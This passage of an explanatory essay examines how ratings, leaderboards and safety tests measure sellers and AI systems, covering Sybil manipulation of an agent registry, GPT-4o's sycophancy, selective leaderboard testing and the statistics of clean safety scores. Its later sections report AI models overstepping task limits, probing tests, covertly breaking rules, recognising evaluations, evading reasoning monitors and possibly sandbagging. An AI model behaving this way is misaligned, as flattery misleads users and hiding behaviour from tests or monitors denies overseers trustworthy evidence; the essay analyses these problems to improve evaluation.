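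The price a buyer paid also affects the rating. In ConsumerAffairs' *Star ratings may be fooling shoppers, a new study finds*, the researcher Zeng says that people judge expensive products by a higher standard. A good product that is later discounted may therefore still have low ratings from people who paid full price. De Langhe and colleagues, however, found that more expensive products had higher ratings. Both can be true if buyers are happier with expensive products overall, but would be even happier with them at a lower price.

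### Which differences ratings can reveal

The favourable and unfavourable findings are mostly about different kinds of failure. Ratings work well when failures are common and buyers notice them. The model of Hui and colleagues can show how quickly they become less useful when failures are rare. Suppose that every buyer leaves an honest rating, and that a shopper again starts with a 69.5% belief that a seller is the better of two types. The odds are then 0.695 ÷ 0.305, or about 2.3 to 1. Being 95% sure requires odds of 19 to 1. Each good sale multiplies the odds by the better type's success rate divided by the worse type's, so the number of flawless sales needed is

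n = ln(19 ÷ 2.3) ÷ ln(better rate ÷ worse rate)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Better seller's good sales | Worse seller's good sales | Flawless sales needed |
|---|---|---|
| 88.4% | 49.3% | 4 |
| 95% | 80% | 13 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 235 |
| Any rate | The same rate | No number is enough |

A seller who disappoints half of all customers is easy to recognise, but it takes hundreds of sales to tell a seller who fails once in 100 orders from one who fails once in 1,000, even if every buyer leaves a rating. That tenfold difference in risk may be the one that matters to a buyer about to pay $2,000 in advance.

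The last row applies whenever two sellers' customers report equally good experiences. A seller who plans to disappear next month may serve customers as well this month as an honest competitor does. The row also covers the card sellers in Jin and Kato's study whose customers couldn't tell a 7 from a 9, and two smoke alarms that look the same and have never been near a fire. More ratings of the same kind would not help buyers tell them apart, but an expert's inspection could reveal the worse card, and a laboratory test could reveal the worse alarm. Neither would identify the seller who plans to disappear, so the buyer would need protection such as escrow.

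## Ratings of AI systems by users and by other agents

AI systems now receive ratings much as online sellers do. Chatbot users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and visitors to comparison websites vote for the better of two answers. Public registries can hold ratings of software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks and pay for services on someone's behalf. The developers of these systems benefit from high ratings, as sellers do.

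### A public registry for agents

An AI agent that needs a translation or a price forecast may have to choose between providers it has never dealt with. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a shared place to look up those providers' records. The standard keeps agents' identities and ratings on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together and no single company controls. It defines an identity registry, a reputation registry for feedback and a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work. The identity and reputation registries have been running on the Ethereum blockchain since 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base since early February.

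The rules for giving feedback became looser between the early drafts and the working version. In the first draft, an agent that accepted a task also gave the client permission to rate it. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept the permission and limited scores to between 0 and 100. In the working version, any account can rate an agent except those belonging to the agent's owner or operator. The rater needs no permission or evidence of a transaction, and can enter almost any number, positive or negative. Under the earlier rules, an agent could withhold permission from clients who seemed likely to complain, but now people who have never used an agent can rate it.

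For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. By then people had registered 173,473 agents and submitted about 155,300 ratings. Few registrations were for working agents. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that named at least one service. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 agents with ratings had no registration file at all, so a client could not have learned from the registry what they did or how to reach them.

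### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before anyone can rely on it in a market with dishonest raters:

- All the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few dishonest ratings cannot move the average as far as the rater likes.
- Each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
- Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain from it.

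They found that the reputation registry met none of them.

The scales differ because raters label each number with a tag they choose, and no rule fixes what a tag means. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter were 86 or higher. Some raters apparently used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. If one client gives an agent 5 out of 5 and another gives it 90 out of 100, the average of the raw numbers is 47.5. On Base, raters submitted 764 values above 100, of which 730 were revenue figures.

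Raters can attach evidence of a real interaction, either a file with proof of payment or a link to the task, but between 98.7% and 100% of ratings on each blockchain had neither. Attaching evidence is optional, so its absence doesn't prove that the interactions never happened. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether raters on Base had paid anyone during the study period through an authorised transfer of the digital dollar USDC, a payment method agents commonly use. Only 6.2% had, and the other raters wrote 94.9% of the ratings. Some of them may have used free agents or paid in another way, but that is unlikely to explain nearly the whole market.

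### How many ratings move a score

Because the registry accepts almost any number, a single rating can move an average to almost any value. To change the average of n ratings from m to a target T, a manipulator submits one rating of (n + 1)T − nm. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

A maximum and minimum for each rating would prevent this, but a manipulator could still submit many perfect ratings. After k of them, the average is (nm + k × max) ÷ (n + k), where max is the highest rating allowed. Setting this equal to T and solving for k gives

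k = n(T − m) ÷ (max − T)

rounded up to a whole number. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 85 out of 100 needs 20 × 5 ÷ 10 = 10 perfect ratings to reach 90. Reaching 95 takes 40, and reaching 99 takes 280, because each perfect rating raises the average less as it gets closer to the maximum. A buyer who insists on 99 therefore makes manipulation 28 times as expensive as one who accepts 90. At the median price of a rating on Base, however, 280 ratings cost only about 76 cents.

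Most agents have far fewer than 20 ratings. The average per agent is 2.0 on Ethereum, 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain and 4.3 on Base. Xiong and colleagues looked only at tags that seem to use a scale of 0 to 100 and calculated that the median agent on each blockchain needs one perfect rating to reach 90. Submitting that rating costs only the transaction fee, between $0.0027 and $0.055. By comparison, a fake review of a $25 product on Amazon cost the seller $19.37 in the earlier example.

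Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating there. This comparison shows that manipulation is cheap, but it does not show how profitable it is, since a manipulator cannot collect an agent's past income. The small payments also suggest that little money depended on most of these scores in early 2026. The stakes may be growing, since *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchain-based markets by October.

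### Raters with a common source of money

A new blockchain account usually needs a little money for transaction fees, and someone who runs hundreds of accounts will often fund them all from one place. Xiong and colleagues looked for these Sybil accounts by tracing who first funded each rater's account and flagging raters with a common source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
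| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters flagged as Sybil accounts | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Accounts funded from the same source may have different owners, because an exchange or an app may fund the accounts of many unrelated customers. The behaviour of some groups more strongly suggests a common owner. On BNB Smart Chain, one account had funded 20 raters who submitted 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all the ratings there, and 73% of these raters' scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no transactions after that.

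Among agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11.0 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base. Many of these ratings may come from automated programs that rate long lists of agents without trying to promote any particular one. The ratings on Ethereum look more like deliberate promotion. Of the rated agents there that had a valid registration file and named a service, 81% had ratings from flagged raters. Among those that also had other ratings for comparison, the flagged raters' ratings raised the median score by 15.9 points.

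Proof of payment did not identify the more reliable ratings. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of ratings with a claimed proof of payment, the same share as for ratings without evidence. Nearly all the payment codes they could check matched real payments into one shared escrow account, but the records do not link those payments to the agents rated.

If scores measured how good an AI agent is, an agent with a high score on one blockchain should tend to have a high score on another. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between their two scores was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

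### The case for publishing raw ratings

ERC-8004 was not designed to use the plain average as a measure of trust. Its later draft warns that Sybil accounts can inflate the reputation of fake agents. The draft says the protocol contributes by making ratings public in a common format, and it leaves others to build scoring systems from them, for example by rating the raters. The working version also requires anyone who asks for an average to choose whose ratings to include. By this reasoning, the registry should be judged on whether someone can build a good score from its records.

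Xiong and colleagues reply that services for rating the raters do not yet exist, that filtering by tag fails when people use the same tag for different scales, and that outside scoring services rely on the same doubtful records. QuickNode's registry viewer (2026), for instance, counts only ratings between 0 and 100 with an approved tag. This rule excludes the revenue figures but not a fake score of 100.

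On BNB Smart Chain and Base, most rated agents have no unflagged ratings from which to calculate a score. Ethereum's records may be more useful. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David analysed those records up to 9 June 2026 and found that more active agents tended to have higher adjusted reputations, but cautions that the relationship is not strictly causal. Owners who work hard to make an agent busy may also work hard to get it good ratings.

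### Training a chatbot on approval

False ratings of an agent mislead its next client without changing the agent, but ratings of a chatbot can change how it behaves, because its developer may use them in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how training on ratings contributed to a failure of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI combines several reward signals to score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. An update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

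The updated model was too eager to please, a fault researchers call sycophancy. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

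An invented example shows how adding a signal can reverse what training rewards. A user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has a weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

frank: 0.9(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.9 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.7 + 0.2w

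Training favours the frank answer as long as w is below 40%. Above that, it makes flattery more likely, even though the main signal still favours frankness just as much.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company had little to gain from falsely admitting a mistake. But the same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI says only that each change may have played a part. It reports no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data, so it is unknown how much that data contributed.

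OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and chose to rely on the users' reactions. Those reactions were poor evidence about sycophancy because the trial measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well in it.

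Honest ratings can cause this problem too. Employers on the freelance site gave some high scores out of sympathy, but a ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up may be sincerely pleased. The user often can't tell at that moment whether the advice is good, just as buyers of baseball cards couldn't tell a 7 from a 9. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help more when bad advice has visible consequences, such as a failed business, than when users never find out that an answer was wrong. In its fuller account, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model.

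### From votes to a ranking

Public leaderboards also rely on users' approval, but users compare two systems at a time. The best known started in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer.

To turn the votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two models' scores determines how often each should win. On the scale that the leaderboard uses, a model with a lead of d points should win a share of votes equal to

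1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

Two models with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of winning a vote between them. A lead of 100 points raises the leader's chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. A computer searches for the scores that make the actual votes most likely, and the site ranks the models by score. Readers can compare two models that have never faced each other, as long as both have faced some of the same opponents.

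Pairwise voting avoids some of the problems with star ratings. Scores can't bunch up at the top of the scale because it has no maximum, and one model gains no advantage over another when voters become more generous to all of them. But votes still measure only what people prefer. One model may win 64% of its comparisons because its answers are more accurate, and another because it is more charming. Both would have the same score, and more votes would not show why each one won.

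### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can also gain an advantage by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. It alleges that an undisclosed policy let a few favoured companies test many versions of a model privately and release only the best one. The conference version reports that one company tested 27 private versions.

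Some of the researchers had a stake in the leaderboard. The AI company Cohere, whose models compete on it, presents the study on its website as its own work. In a passage quoted by the blogger Willison, the researchers say they noticed in late 2024 that their model Aya Expanse was appearing in fewer comparisons than commercial rivals. They learned about the private tests when they asked the organisers why.

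Picking the best of many results favours luck as well as quality. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each gets 2,000 votes against opponents of the same strength. Chance alone gives each score a typical error of about 8 points. The highest of the 27 scores will on average be about 16 points too high, so the company can publish a better score without building a better model. If the published version then collects another 2,000 votes, the average excess falls to about 8 points, because the company didn't use the new votes to choose that version.

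Arena disputes both the size of the advantage and the charge of favouritism. It says the study's claimed gain of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as votes accumulate. The method used above gives about 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is reasonable. An 11-point lead means winning only 51.6% of comparisons instead of 50%, though it could still change the order of models with nearly equal scores.

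If the versions really differ in quality, choosing the best one can raise the score by much more. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find better models. That is fair if the winner is better in ways that matter to its future users. But the test selects the version that voters like most, and the GPT-4o update shows that users can like a version for bad reasons.

On access, Arena replies that it has published its policy on unreleased models since March 2024, and that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows. In early 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, more than some larger companies had tested. But Arena promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone may test several versions. This suggests that the existing policy was unclear on this, which would have given an advantage to developers who knew to ask.

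Arena also promised to label a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, until the published model had received 2,000 new votes. This would remove most of the effect of luck, but it would not show readers the scores of the versions that the developer dropped. Those versions are missing from the leaderboard, just as a seller's score does not reflect dissatisfied buyers who never leave a rating. Under the policy it updated in September 2025, the company lists only generally available models and records changes to its ranking method in a public log (LMArena, 2025). It also releases part of its voting data, so outsiders can check some of its calculations.

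### Separate scores for separate tasks

Several proposals for rating agents would replace the single score with one for each type of work. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) imagine a client who needs a security check of software that handles $10 million. One agent has fixed bugs in 500 tasks, with a 92% success rate in automated tests. Another has done only 50 such tasks but has also completed 30 security checks, and expert reviewers judged 85% of those checks successful. A combined score would favour the first agent. The proposal gives each agent a separate record for security work, where expert reviews count for more than automated tests, so the second agent gets the job.

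That is probably the right choice, but the evidence for it is limited. With 30 tasks, an observed rate of 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 94%. Dividing a record by task makes each part more relevant but less precise, as it does when a marketplace divides sales by price. The proposal has not been tested, and it leaves open how to measure the strength of different reviews.

*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) proposes making up for short records by letting reputation pass from one agent to another. When an agent with a good reputation in medicine pays another for medical work, the second agent's medical reputation rises, but its reputation in law hardly changes. In tests, attacks by groups of fake agents reduced the accuracy of the system's recommendations by at most four percentage points. But the test market had only 50 agents, fewer than the 80 accounts that one operator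 funded on Base, so the result needs confirming in a larger market. Seliuchenko also works for a company in the agent business.

### Evidence that the work took place

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a payment or task that the registry itself can verify. This would exclude ratings from people who never dealt with the agent and make fake ratings more expensive. Manipulators could still buy from agents they control, as sellers can buy from their own shops, so the requirement would work best with fees that manipulators cannot recover. Higher rating costs would also affect honest clients, many of whom may not bother to leave a rating even when it is nearly free.

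Checking the work itself provides stronger evidence than proving that someone paid for it. ERC-8004's validation registry is meant for such checks. For example, an independent party can repeat a calculation, and it loses a deposit if it reports the result falsely. However, nobody had put the registry into operation on the three blockchains by the end of the study. Repeating the work is also a better check on a calculation than on legal advice, where two competent reviewers may disagree. Chishti and colleagues add that agents can learn to pass familiar tests without being good at the work, and that reviewers can collude with the agents they review. They suggest using new test tasks and choosing reviewers at random.

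Even a verified record may describe a different system from the one a client is about to hire. An agent's owner can replace the software behind it while keeping its identity, or sell the identity along with its ratings. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) presents Cairn, a rating platform where raters are asked for evidence with each rating and old ratings gradually lose weight, much as they do in Jøsang and Ismail's system. Reducing the weight of old ratings limits how long a new model benefits from its predecessor's record, but it does not protect the first clients after a switch. A registry could start a new record whenever the model changes, if owners report the change or someone can detect it.

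### Limiting what fake accounts can do

Xiong and colleagues also suggest replacing the average with the median, so that one extreme rating has little effect, and limiting how much each rater can contribute. On Base, one account had rated the same agent 1,181 times. But agents have only about four ratings each, so a manipulator could outvote the honest raters and control the median with five fake accounts, at a total cost of little more than a cent on Base. The limit therefore has to apply to each person or funding source, not just each account, and someone who funds every account separately could still get around it.

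AgentValve limits how much money fake accounts can obtain, whatever their ratings. Participants are connected by links, each with a maximum amount that one trusts another with. A payment goes through only if a chain of links, or several chains together, has enough unused capacity between the payer and the provider. If honest participants' links to an attacker's accounts total $20, honest clients can have at most $20 at risk with the attacker at any time. Creating 10,000 more accounts does not raise this limit, because every payment to them has to pass through the same links.

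After a payment, good feedback makes the capacity available again, while bad feedback removes it permanently. An attacker could therefore pose as a customer and make false complaints to use up the links between honest participants. AgentValve limits this by requiring attackers to pay honest providers before they can do such damage, and by restricting the length of the chains. With a maximum of four links, an attacker can destroy at most $3 of capacity between honest participants for each dollar paid to honest providers.

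In tests with Ethereum transaction data and simulated attacks, losses stayed within the calculated limit. Approving a common payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21. That is reasonable for a $50 job but too much for many current agent payments, since the median agent in the Base sample had received only $0.70 in total. The system also needs an initial group of honest participants, and someone has to choose them, which restores some of the central control that an open registry was supposed to avoid.

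AgentValve limits clients' losses even when the ratings are wrong. A dishonest agent with a perfect score can take no more than the capacity of the links leading to it. A marketplace can similarly limit an exit scam by holding part of a seller's money until delivery. But a client comparing two honest agents would still need reliable ratings or a test of their work to know which translates better.

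## What a near-perfect safety test score says about an AI system

Developers also test AI systems in ways that do not depend on users' approval. When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that includes the results of its safety tests. Some of these results are as close to perfect as eBay sellers' scores.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a safety test result for GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. The test gave the model a difficult or impossible task and checked whether it would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, a score of 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI ran it without the safeguards used in its products.

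OpenAI built the test, ran it and reported the result. The idea came from an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* says that during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models became so focused on solving the task that they tried to get at information about the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test of this kind, in which the model works on difficult hacking problems and can exploit a honeypot, a decoy left as bait.

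A test built around a known failure is good evidence about whether the developer has fixed that failure, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which tests it had built after training and how the honeypot test relates to training. OpenAI also added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

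### How much a clean result supports

The result is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra behaves better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that oversteps 48% of the time has about a 1 in 690 chance of completing ten independent runs without overstepping, so even a very small test could show the improvement.

Showing that failures are rare takes far more runs. If a system passes 1,000 runs in a row, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, by the rule of three. The table compares tests of different sizes.

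| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion cases at that rate | Chance that a model with a 0.1% failure rate passes every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260 million | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 30 million | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 | Less than 0.01% |

A failure rate of 0.1% means a million failures in a billion requests. A model with that rate would still get through a test of 1,000 runs without a failure more than a third of the time. If the developer rounds to whole percentages, even four failures in 1,000 runs appear as a failure rate of 0%.

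The figures in the table assume independent runs. A developer who repeats 20 problems 50 times each has tried only 20 situations.

A 0.1% failure rate on a safety test would mean a million failures in a billion requests if every request resembled the test, but most requests to a chatbot do not. If one request in 10,000 puts the model in a situation like the one tested, a billion requests contain 100,000 such situations, and the model fails in 100 of them. Attackers raise the number of failures because they choose their requests and can try again. Someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts against a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

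### When one task takes a hundred steps

A rate per request also understates the risk when an AI agent carries out a long task, because a single bad step can spoil the whole. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 independent steps with a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

The calculation for ten linked dealings also applies to an agent whose tasks take 100 steps. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it finishes 90% of its tasks. To finish 99% of them, it needs a success rate of about 99.99% per step. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its effective rate rises to 99.5%, and it finishes 61% of its tasks.

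Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the share of steps an agent gets right is a poor guide to the share of tasks it completes. If an agent misunderstands one in ten 100-step tasks, makes ten wrong steps in each of those and makes no mistakes elsewhere, it gets 99% of its steps right and completes 90% of its tasks. With the same step accuracy but independent mistakes, it would complete about 37%. Anyone deciding whether to delegate long tasks needs results for whole tasks of that length.

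### Estimating failures too rare for a sample

A developer cannot run a billion tests before every release, but there are ways to learn more from a small number. One is to test dangerous situations far more often than they occur, and then correct for having done so. Suppose that one real request in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, and that a model fails on 5% of those and on no others. Its overall failure rate is five in a million, so a random sample of 1,000 requests has only a 0.5% chance of containing a failure. If the developer instead tests 1,000 dangerous requests, about 50 will fail. The estimated overall rate is then

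(50 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 5 in a million

or about 5,000 failures in a billion requests, with a 95% range from roughly 3,800 to 6,500. The method needs a good estimate of how common the dangerous requests are. It also misses any kind of danger the testers did not think of.

A more general version, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare output likely, then weights each one to account for how rarely it occurs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) found that importance sampling did better than a method that extrapolates from a model's internal calculations, and that both did better than random sampling. But they worked with small models and precisely defined outputs, and "harmful advice" is much harder to define.

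Another approach measures how close a model comes to failing. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer 99,999 times and a harmful one once. A single run would almost certainly count as a pass, but researchers can estimate each prompt's probability of a harmful answer and track how the highest probability rises as they test more prompts. In an invented example, the highest probability is one in a million for 100 prompts, one in 100,000 for 1,000 prompts and one in 10,000 for 10,000 prompts. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10 million prompts will produce a harmful answer one time in ten, even though the test may never have produced one.

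Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, their forecasts remained accurate when the number of prompts increased by up to a thousandfold. But the forecasts apply only to more prompts of the same kind, so they don't cover new tricks for getting past the model's safeguards.

Pass marks can be wrong. Developers increasingly use models to grade models, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), objects that most of Anthropic's card for that model consists of Claude evaluating Claude. He quotes one check in which Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts for signs that Claude was refusing or deliberately underperforming. If such a grader detects only half of the real cases, finding none in 1,000 transcripts puts the upper limit on the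 true rate at about 0.6% instead of 0.3%. If the grader has the same blind spots as the model it grades, grading more transcripts does not correct for them.

### What a test counts as a pass

Anthropic's harmless response rate is the figure closest to a seller's percent positive. It is the share of harmless answers a model gives to requests that clearly break Anthropic's usage policy. *Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a rate of 97.84% for that model and about 99.2% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Those rates mean about 22 harmful answers per 1,000 for Mythos Preview and about 8 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had changed the tests since earlier cards, for example by adding questions about illegal drugs, so readers comparing cards from different months should check that the tests are the same.

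Some of Anthropic's cards give margins of error, from which a reader can work out the approximate size of the test. In 2025 Anthropic reported 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, plus or minus 0.29 points. If that is an ordinary 95% margin, the number of answers was about

1.96² × 0.9876 × 0.0124 ÷ 0.0029² ≈ 5,600

of which about 70 were harmful. That is enough to estimate the rate well for these requests. But each was a single message in English, and real users write in other languages and keep talking after the first answer.

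In November 2026, Anthropic described some of the weaknesses of such tests, writing that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as reported by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, but it would not help a person in crisis. A model that handles a first message well may fail by the fifth if the user escalates gradually. Results can also depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the options. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers, and checking automated graders against human experts.

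The same model can also be safer in one product than in another. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model handled harmful requests better on the company's chat site, where it receives standing safety instructions, than when developers connected to it without such instructions. A company that builds a product on Opus 5 cannot assume that the chat site's score applies to that product.

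### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

Two models with the same test score can differ considerably in use. The clearest recent example involves ability rather than safety. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index.

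Epoch also gives models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools as employees do, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the November results, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82% (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

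Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark results can differ from performance in real work. Test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and choose difficulty levels that separate new models from old ones, and developers sometimes train models for the tests. An index built from such results may not measure how two models differ at office work.

The 17-point gap comes from one employer's tasks and graders, so it might be smaller or reversed elsewhere. None of the six models compared met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. A model can satisfy 82% of the requirements and still produce nothing that a manager would accept without changes, just as an agent can get 99% of its steps right and fail most of its tasks.

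Like a seller's percentage that counts a late parcel and a fraud alike, a safety score doesn't distinguish minor failures from serious ones. Two models may both refuse 99.5% of harmful requests, but the failures of one may be insults and those of the other instructions for making poisons.

### Models that recognise the test

Every test relies on the assumption that the system would behave the same way when it isn't being tested. A marketplace that sends out test buyers learns little if sellers can recognise them. The corresponding problem for AI models is evaluation awareness, which is when a model's reasoning or behaviour shows that it recognises it is probably being tested.

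In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a group of people and 50% for guessing. Because the models were asked, this doesn't show that they would notice a test unprompted, and a model that does notice may not act differently.

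In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, which is a score of 99.6%. But the models often noted in their written reasoning that the situation might be a test. The researchers found that covert actions became rarer when they increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests.

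A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model recognises a share r of its tests and never fails those, and that in real use it never believes it is in a test. Its failure rate in real use is then

observed failure rate ÷ (1 − r)

If a model recognises 90% of its safety tests and never fails the ones it recognises, an observed failure rate of 0.1% means a rate of 1% in use, because all the failures come from the other 10% of tests. If the same model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, only 100 of them are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate there rises from 0.3% to 3%. If a model recognises every test, its score is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

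Nobody knows r precisely, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Kumari, citing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, writes that the company found its models recognised tests and changed their behaviour in some scenarios. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes as a limitation of its argument. More realistic tests should help, but Anthropic concedes that its methods for measuring the problem are imperfect.

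OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, or recognising that it is being tested, than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which weakens one of the main ways to detect whether a model recognises a test. Mowshowitz concludes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that without a change of course, future versions will always know when they are in a test. The card's comparison does not establish this, because a model can show more signs of awareness than its predecessor and still fail to recognise many tests.

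A model may also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's high-level biology tests, while two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research and SecureBio, found large improvements and mixed results, respectively. Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that the model detected that it was being tested and held back. His suspicion is reasonable, but the evaluators used different tests, and models often improve at some tasks while getting worse at others, so the disagreement would not be surprising even without sandbagging.

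A model might also suspect a test everywhere, including in real use. It would then behave well everywhere, as a seller would if they thought every customer was an inspector. In the formula above, this would bring the rate in use back towards the observed rate. The protection would fail once the model had convincing evidence that a situation was real, and the most consequential situations may be the hardest to fake.

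### Crashes over 270 million miles

Some measured rates deserve much more confidence. The driverless taxi company Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver, up to June 2026. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

If human drivers would have had four injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 in all, an 82% reduction would leave about 194. Chance typically moves a count of that size by about 14, so the 95% range for the reduction would run from about 79% to 85%. The miles came from ordinary service rather than staged situations, so there was no separate test for a car to detect. Injury crashes are also hard to overlook, and human drivers provide a standard of comparison. Most safety tests of language models lack these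 advantages.

Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how well it matched the human drivers to its own routes. But an error in the matching would have to be very large to explain the whole 82% reduction.

The same miles are much weaker evidence about deaths. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet drove 270 million miles without a death, the rule of three would give an upper bound on its death rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the human average. A fleet's average also does not cover every kind of road. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered an area closed for construction. Millions of uneventful miles on city streets were little help in predicting that.

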